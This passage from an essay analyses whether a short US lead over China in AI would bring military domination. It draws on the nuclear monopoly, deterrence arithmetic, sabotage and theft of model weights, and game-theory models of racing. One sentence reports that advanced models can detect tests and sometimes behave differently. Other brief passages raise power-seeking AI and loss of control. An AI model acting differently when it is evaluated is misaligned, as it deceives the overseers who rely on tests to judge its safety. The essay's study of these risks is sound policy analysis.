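| Cyber operation against a well-defended target | Learning how the target works and getting access to it | Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took several years to prepare |
| AI for planning and intelligence | Testing, approval and training | More than 12 months for approval in the United States |
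| A new weapon in quantity | Factories, materials and training | The first atomic bomb test came 31 months after the first nuclear chain reaction |
| Defence against a large missile attack | Building a huge system and keeping up with countermeasures | No country has one, more than 40 years after President Reagan proposed it |

A lead of eight months would probably matter most in cyber operations. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, and AI that finds flaws quickly could shorten the preparation for an attack. Mateusz thinks AI would help less with the slowest part, gathering intelligence and arranging the circumstances in which an attack can work. The rival would also catch up quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by only four to seven months in hacking by mid-2026.

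A successful cyberattack could still do great harm before the victim repairs its systems. Fearon accepts that a state able to disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly. But the attacker would lose most of what it had gained once the victim recovered, unless it followed up with force.

With mass-produced weapons, the outcome depends on industry as much as on AI. Fearon suspects that the most important military use of AGI will be to make arms production more efficient, and that success will depend on how well a society can reorganise itself. China's manufacturing strength could make its *T* shorter than America's, which would reduce an American head start even if Chinese models stayed just as far behind.

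### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only state with the atomic bomb for four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949, and it did not come to dominate the world. That monopoly lasted about six times as long as China's present lag in AI.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The U.S. government's declassified count is two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. They could not be used at short notice, because a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In early 1948, the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

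American planners also doubted that the bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union had recently won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people. The committee expected that the attack would neither force the Soviet Union to surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

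Threats didn't achieve much either. During the monopoly, Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

American leaders also did not want to start a nuclear war to keep their lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. President Truman never ordered one. The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. Just before the Soviet test, the CIA thought it would most likely happen in mid-1953. Spies inside the American project had given Moscow the design, which saved Soviet scientists a lot of time.

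AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* says that the atomic bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could help the leading state. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so superintelligent AI wouldn't be scarce at first, as atomic bombs were. It might let a state disarm an enemy without killing millions, which a government could find easier to order than a nuclear attack. AI might also help scientists invent the next weapon, which the bomb did not.

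Other differences favour the follower in AI. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while China now has hundreds. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design, but Soviet industry still had to spend years producing plutonium, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run it at once on chips they already had. The nuclear case shows that a state can be far ahead in the most powerful weapon of its time and gain much less than domination from it, but these differences mean it doesn't prove that a lead in AI would also bring little advantage.

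### If AI progress becomes very fast

An eight-month lead would matter more if technology advanced faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecasting project, argued in a 2019 essay that even a gradual "takeoff", the rise of AI from human ability to far beyond it, could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. His main reason was that a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a wider technological gap as progress speeds up. Kaj Sotala had argued in 2016 that such an advantage doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but he was writing about an AI acting against humanity, so his argument only partly applies to rival states.

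In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's speed, an eight-month lead would equal nearly seven years of progress at today's rate, longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted. At a hundred times, it would equal 67 years, roughly the difference between an air force of 1945 and one of 2012.

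This calculation assumes that AI speeds up design, testing and construction equally. AI might compress ten years of design work into one without shortening the time it takes to test missiles or build factories. After eight months, the leader would have about seven years' worth of design progress but only eight months' worth of new factories. Its army would look much like it does today, and by then the rival would have good designs too.

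A short lead would be enough only if AI also sped up manufacturing, for instance with robots that build more robots, or if the leader had a weapon made almost entirely of software. Neither is impossible. Fast progress also makes the rival's misjudgements more serious. If progress is ten times faster than usual, a state that takes three months to realise what is happening loses the equivalent of over two years of ordinary progress.

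### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that this is why nuclear weapons changed international politics so much. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its existence can outbid a stronger one with less at stake.

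To change this, AI would have to enable a disarming first strike, which destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons before it can fire them, or provide a nearly perfect defence against those that survive a strike.

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could reveal the locations of missile submarines and mobile land-based launchers. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, considers these dangers along with attacks on command networks and improved missile defences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive.

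A simple calculation shows how demanding a first strike is. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

and on average two will survive. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of complete success rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one-in-five risk of losing a city or more. The attacker also couldn't know whether its true chance was 99.9 percent or 95, because it can never rehearse the whole operation. This is Fearon's main point. He also cites Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys.

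The calculation doesn't apply to an attack that could disable every launcher at once, such as one on the network that carries the order to fire. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. He adds that the network would only be disabled temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it recovered.

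Missile defence looks even harder, because the attacker can add decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defence. If missile submarines did become easy to find at sea, one of Fearon's correspondents suggests, countries could keep them in large lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

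Fearon's case is weaker over short periods because these countermeasures take time. If AI exposed China's submarines, China couldn't move them all within a month. Fearon doubts that any leader would deliberately exploit such a gap, given the risk of being wrong. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Nuclear deterrence also does little to protect a state's lesser interests, because few people would believe that a state would risk its own destruction over a minor island or a trade dispute. A leader in AI might therefore win local wars, take disputed territory or damage a rival's economy without provoking a nuclear response. Fearon mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. These losses would be serious, but they would not amount to domination.

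### Theft

A rival that stole the leader's AI would end the leader's monopoly at once. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Mateusz recounts it, China is about six months behind American companies until it steals a model's weights early in 2027. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage mentions a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of Google's trade secrets by a Chinese national. Because of this danger, Aschenbrenner makes better security at AI companies a condition of his plan.

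Stealing an American model wouldn't make China equal to America. With about a seventh of America's compute, China could run about a seventh as many copies. Delaney thinks China might not be able to compete even with the same models. But it might not need to compete everywhere. Those copies might be enough to find holes in its own defences, and it would know what the American AI could do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

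Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than wait to find out whether its own nuclear weapons still worked. The sabotage could range from covert interference in a training run to an attack on data centres. Each state would know this and so would not seek a dominant lead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

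Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives his own odds for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent, which he takes as the chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI by at least six months. But his second step already includes a delay of that length. By his numbers, the chance of a six-month delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also gives up. These odds are one researcher's guesses, but the difference matters because sabotage could erase most of an eight-month lead even if the leader refused to back down.

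Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. A data centre is easy to see, but Brundage notes that outsiders probably can't tell by looking whether it is used for civilian or military work. The decisive advance might also be a better method that needs no new buildings. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, though he thinks predicting its consequences would be harder, and influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods can lead to superintelligence.

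Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a nuclear attack is a single, obvious event. AI improves gradually, so the leader could take many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

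An attack on American data centres could also escalate. It might look like the start of a general war, because the data centres are on American soil and serve banks and the armed forces as well as AI laboratories. A state could begin with minor sabotage to show that it was serious. The other side might read this as a warning and negotiate, or as weakness and retaliate. To reduce the risk, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose clear rules of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

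It is also uncertain whether sabotage would work for long, because the leader could move its computers underground or spread training over many sites. That would be slow and expensive, as Delaney points out, and the delay might let the rival catch up. Hendrycks and his co-authors want strong security around AI models to keep terrorists from getting them, but the same security would make sabotage harder. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might prefer that companies not adopt the highest level of protection.

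The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence altogether. It argues that each state has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can, because the first to get AGI gains so much. This would follow if being first brought immediate and total victory. But if the leader needs months or years to convert AI into power, and its rival keeps its nuclear weapons, the rival has much less reason to rush.

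### Preventive attack

Open military attack is the extreme form of sabotage. States have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Brundage thinks the usual reasons for expecting restraint are weaker with AI, because the Cold War powers had years to develop rules and channels of communication, while a breakthrough in AI could change the situation in weeks.

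Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other to stop its AI development. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary business activity. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten a government just as much.

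As Katzke and Futerman argue, the assumptions that make a race attractive also give rivals a motive to attack. An advocate of racing can't easily claim both that a lead would let one state dominate and that rivals won't attack to prevent it. Doubt that a lead would bring dominance makes an attack less likely, but it weakens the case for racing equally.

### Whether the leader would use its advantage

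The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, despite being well ahead in nuclear weapons, or North Korea in the early 2000s, when that country was close to getting them. Mateusz takes this as evidence that the United States wouldn't attack China to preserve a lead in AI, and he asks what the lead would then be for.

Advocates could answer that a dominant state rarely has to attack, because other states give way when they know it could. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI rests on this idea. But other states will give way only if they believe the threat, and a record of restraint makes it less believable.

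Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to win from one large enough to win with almost no losses or risk. A state with a decisive advantage might still leave its rival alone if a confrontation meant losing trade or accepting a small risk to its own cities. It would be more tempted to confront its rival if it could win with almost no such losses or risk.

China can't count on American restraint, though. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise in advance not to overthrow the Chinese government, perhaps by training its AI to refuse to help. He doubts that any promise would bind a state that no longer had to fear anyone. The people in control might also change. Fearon cites research on how a head of state, an officer or the leader of an AI project might use AI loyal to one person to seize power at home. Such a ruler might not share the scruples of an elected government.

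### What domination would require

If each of the five premises had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of domination would be 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The 70 percent figure is only illustrative, but a conclusion that depends on several likely premises can still be unlikely. The premises also tend to be true or false together, because very fast progress would make new weapons more likely, increase the value of a short lead and leave rivals less time to respond. Someone who expects such progress can therefore reasonably think domination far more likely than someone who doesn't.

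At the speeds seen so far, an eight-month lead in AI is too short for one nuclear power to dominate another. For the United States to dominate China, American AI would have to produce a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. American leaders would have to trust that method without a full test and deploy it before China matched the AI behind it or protected its weapons in some other way. Until then, they would have to keep China from stealing the AI, sabotaging it or attacking first. They would also have to keep control of the AI throughout and be willing to use it against a country of 1.4 billion people.

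## When racing leaves both sides worse off

A government may race for a lead in AI because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the lead would let it dominate its rival. The rival may then race too, and both could end up worse off than if neither had raced. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this would happen.

### A game between two states

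Suppose two states will share AI benefits worth 10 units, and each can race or hold back. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is zero if neither races, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do. All the numbers in this game are invented to show how the choice works.

Two states that hold back get 5 each. Two states that race also divide the benefits equally, because neither gets ahead, but they have only a 60 percent chance of having anything to divide:

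0.6 × 10 / 2 = 3 each.

Mutual racing is negative-sum because the two states end up with 6 between them instead of 10. Whether they race anyway depends on how much a state would get by racing while the other does not.

If a lone racer takes 90 percent of the benefits, it can expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and its rival 0.8. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings 7.2 instead of 5 against a rival that holds back, and 3 instead of 0.8 against a rival that races. So both race and get 3, although both could have had 5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

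If a lone racer takes only 60 percent, it can expect 4.8 and its rival 3.2. Each state then does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so the two wouldn't need a treaty. A state that holds back gets 5 instead of 4.8 if its rival also holds back, and 3.2 instead of 3 if its rival races.

Being left behind may also be harmful in itself, for example if the leader can bully its rival. If we subtract 0.5 for this harm, the state left behind gets 2.7, which is less than the 3 it would get by racing too. Each state's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

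| Lone racer's share | Lone racer gets | State left behind gets | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | 0.8 | Race | Race |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 60%, and being left behind costs 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | Hold back | Race |

How much trust does the last case require? If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is the better choice when

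5*q* + 2.7(1 − *q*) > 4.8*q* + 3(1 − *q*),

which means *q* must be above 60 percent.

States act on their beliefs about the lone racer's share. If the share is really 60 percent but officials in both countries think it is 90, both will race and get 3 each, though either would have done better by holding back. One mistaken government can be enough to make both race. In the trust dilemma, a state that knows the true share will still race if it learns that its rival believes the share is 90 percent and is about to race.

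With a 20 percent risk, racing alone pays only if the racer's share is above 62.5 percent. A short lag makes so large a share less likely. But the threshold also depends on the risk. If a lone racer takes a share *s* and causes a disaster with probability *r*, racing pays against a restrained rival when

(1 − *r*) × *s* > 0.5.

With a risk of 1 percent, any share above 50.5 percent is enough to make racing alone worthwhile. But racing would also do less harm. If both sides raced and faced a 2 percent chance of disaster, they would get 4.9 each, almost as much as the 5 they would get if both held back.

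The game also leaves out any benefit from getting AI sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases. But to make up for a 40 percent risk, racing would have to raise the total benefits from 10 to about 16.7.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

A state can cut a few safety tests or many. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams, which could be companies or states, that compete to build the first powerful AI.

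Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than taking risks.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

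Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, it is now more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

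With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Each team still wins half the time, because both gave up the same precautions and neither gained an advantage.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
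|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates its rivals sees a rival's win as little better than a disaster, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, because each team is less likely to win by playing safe. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

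The more surprising result is that ignorance is safest. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Close races are the most dangerous because a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for precautions. If the leader took more precautions than its lead allows, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader be only 30 percent safe, while a lead of 1 lets it be completely safe.

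The danger depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Teams in the model also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### What rivals know about each other

The assumption that the best team always wins is the one that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced. In their model, two states compete, and luck can let the weaker one win. If *kᵢ* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

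e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's *k* is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52 percent of the time when *m* = 1 and 99 percent of the time when *m* = 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically reduce safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. In the older model, whether public knowledge was safer depended on the enmity between the states.

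American and Chinese capabilities are fairly public because evaluators compare the two countries' released models every few months. This openness should reduce the danger if a small lead brings little advantage. But if officials think a small lead decides everything, news that the gap has closed gives them a reason to skip tests.

Secrecy can also lead a government to overestimate its rival and give up safety to win a race that the rival has already lost. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

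Secrecy also makes it harder to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they don't race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The earlier finding that ignorance is safest applies to rivals who can't make a deal, but rivals who want one need to see whether the other is keeping to it.

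Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they took account of their opponent's earlier choices. The results suggest that the side that is behind might be the first to cut safety, and that each side's restraint could depend on the other's. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, because they have advisers, laws and much more to lose.

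### Why a race for superintelligence might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They then ask what else would follow from these assumptions.

One consequence is that the rival may attack first. The racing state could avoid this danger in three ways, and all of them cause trouble for the case for racing:

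- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, so there is no need to beat it.
- The racing state might keep its project secret. But the project would need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.
- The rival might hold off because it thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Spying makes this worse. A rival that can steal the leader's work keeps up, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

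The second consequence is a greater risk of losing control of the AI. Gradual progress would give other states time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely quickly. That would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. An AI able to defeat any army would also endanger the country that built it.

Third, if superintelligence can overpower foreign states, the few people who control it can also overpower their fellow citizens. A race makes this more likely because it requires speed and secrecy. Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy from China could lose it to whoever runs the American project.

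The argument works well against people who expect complete domination, but it is much weaker against those who want a modest lead in software or weapons, because a modest lead gives the rival less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back but is better off racing if its rival races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Verification could then be far from perfect and still give a state enough reason to hold back, as they claim.

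However, the low threshold comes from assuming that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone. According to the paper, the analysis still holds if states only mildly prefer restraint. They would still face a trust dilemma, but a much harder one. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a state would have to be 91 percent sure that its rival would hold back, and inspectors would have to miss very little.

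Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which even a state that wants to survive builds superintelligence. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build superintelligence, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

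### The three risks

Rendall and colleagues also list three risks, but the first on their list is losing the race. At most one state can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. An American official who provokes China into racing could therefore bring about the Chinese victory he fears.

The second risk is war, which could start without anyone planning an attack. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two states could each believe they would win a war. For example, one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

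The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race increases this danger by taking time and money away from safety research. They also worry about who is taking part, since a 2020 count found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one unsafe project is enough to cause a disaster, everyone's risk depends on the least cautious developer.

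Two of these authors made a longer case a year earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might use and change them in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Lone racer | State left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
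| After doubting that a lead brings domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers.

The rows show that making a race more dangerous for both sides isn't enough to stop it. In the second row, each state still does better by racing. In the third, racing is as good as restraint against a rival that holds back, and better against one that races. A state has a reason to hold back only in the last row, which assumes that the two states can cooperate and that cooperation brings extra benefits. If they can't cooperate, the argument is much weaker.

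An even lower payoff for the lone racer would strengthen the case for restraint, since losing control of AI would hurt a lone racer too. In the hypothetical game, a state that expects to take 90 percent of the benefits should hold back if racing alone carries more than a 44 percent risk of disaster. A state that expects the winner to take nearly everything and puts the risk at 10 percent will still want to race.

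### Speed and safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why racing could make AI less safe even if nobody cut the budget for safety. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. They will therefore have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

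Advocates of racing reply that safety research depends on having advanced AI. Researchers can't be sure a method that controls today's models will control much stronger ones, and the stronger models might help with the research. If the advocates are right, slowing AI development also slows safety research.

That is a reason to want better models, but not to spend less time with each one. It could justify racing if it attracted enough extra money and researchers to make up for the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because rivals under pressure would put most of their people and AI into making better models.

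Some protections come from laws and agreements between governments rather than from research, and these take time to pass or negotiate. Better AI might help with the details, but it can't make voters or rivals trust a government much sooner.

### If the rival races regardless

If a rival is certain to race, whether a state should hold back depends on how much the winner takes and how much extra harm comes from being left behind. If the winner takes 90 percent, holding back lowers the state's payoff from 3 to 0.8, so the most common objection, that restraint is useless unless the rival joins in, is right. It is also right in the trust dilemma, where holding back lowers the payoff from 3 to 2.7. But if the winner takes 60 percent and being left behind does no extra harm, holding back is better because it halves the risk of disaster.

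A state might therefore be right to race if it were sure that its rival would race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They argue that racing convinces a rival that racing is necessary, while holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

The size of this effect matters. Return to the game in which a lone racer takes 90 percent, and suppose that the rival will certainly race if the first state does. If the first state holds back, the rival races with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth

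5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* = 5 − 4.2*p*,

which is more than 3 if *p* is below about 48 percent. So restraint can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the rival watches what the first state does and usually responds in kind.

But a rival can pretend to hold back, and a state that trusts it might discover a secret project too late to catch up. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but better training methods may eventually make such centres unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an agreement would need strong penalties and that there are few concrete proposals for them. Supporters of an agreement would have to show that inspectors could detect cheating while there was still time to respond.

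### What eight months would buy

Another reply is that AI's danger is a reason to get ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States can "cash in" part of a good lead to make AI safe, since a country eight months ahead has time to stop and fix a problem, unlike one that is only a week ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, because in its model a leader whose lead is known takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

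If the leader pauses, its rival keeps going and eventually catches up. If catching up takes eight months, the leader could pause for at most that long without falling behind. That limit could be longer if the leader had more advanced unreleased models, or close to zero if the rival stole the leader's model.

Aschenbrenner's timetable puts about a year between AGI and superintelligence. An eight-month pause would extend that to about 20 months. If the leader spent the whole pause at the most dangerous point, a stage that would have lasted one month would last nine. Researchers could use that time to study the AI that worried them, with help from the most capable AI they trusted.

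How much this would help depends on how hard it is to control superintelligence, which nobody knows. As an illustration, suppose that solving the problem could take any length of time up to some maximum, with every length equally likely:

| Longest it could take | Chance of solving it in 12 months | Chance of solving it in 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 83% |
| 5 years | 20% | 33% |
| 10 years | 10% | 17% |

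Eight months make a large difference if the problem is fairly easy, but if solving it could take ten years, the leader is still very likely to run out of time.

The pause might also help more than one country. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so the leader would have a reason to share any safety method it found, and the rival to use it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevented unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.

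But none of this shows that racing makes the world safer, because racing shortens the time before AGI and may not lengthen the lead. Suppose racing lets the leader reach AGI a year sooner. If its rival doesn't speed up, the lead grows by a year. The leader has then traded a year of working with weaker models for a year of working with AGI, which could well be worthwhile. If the rival also speeds up by a year, the lead stays the same, and both countries have lost a year of working with weaker models.

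Followers tend to speed up when leaders do, since they can copy much of the leaders' work. If the follower speeds up by six months, the leader gives up 12 months early to gain six later, so each later month would have to be worth at least two earlier ones for racing to be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest if the leader can keep its methods secret and its rival doesn't respond to the race.

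### Whether the leader would stop

A leader also has to be willing to use its lead this way. It can't use the same eight months both to make AI safe and to turn AI into military superiority. A government that raced to dominate its rival would be giving up the advantage it raced for. Pausing would matter most when AI was speeding up science the most, which is also when the government would lose the most progress by pausing for eight months.

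The leader would need to recognise the danger as well. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. A worrying test result might be ambiguous, and officials who feared China could easily find a reason to carry on. They would also have to know how large their lead was. If they weren't sure whether China was eight months behind or two, they might not dare to pause for more than a few weeks.

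A single American company can't use the country's lead over China to pause on its own. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models at or near the frontier within 50 days of each other. A company that stopped for eight months would lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. The government would have to make all the leading American companies stop, or the companies would have to agree to stop together.

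Aschenbrenner assumes that Washington would want to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. A different president might have other priorities, but those who support racing now can't be sure who will be in office when it is time to stop.

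The Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of what the leader in a race would do. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay while they did more calculations. They found this very unlikely, though some continued to worry until the first test. The project did take time to examine a possible catastrophe, but it did not stop when Germany, the rival that had motivated it, surrendered in May 1945. The United States was still at war with Japan, which made stopping harder, and the project was nearly finished. The United States tested the bomb in July and used it against Japan in August.

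A leader that did stop would still have to decide what to do when its rival caught up. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind often doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or it isn't very capable. Pausing until then could therefore remove the rival's reason for caution. The two would also be in a close race, which is when cutting safety is most tempting.

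The leading state might do better to negotiate while it still has a lead. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side loses something by breaking it. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to negotiate safety rules from a position of strength, but he wants it to race first. If the United States is already about seven months ahead, it has something to offer now, and waiting for a larger lead means accepting the risks of a race in the meantime.

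## Whether China is in the race American officials describe

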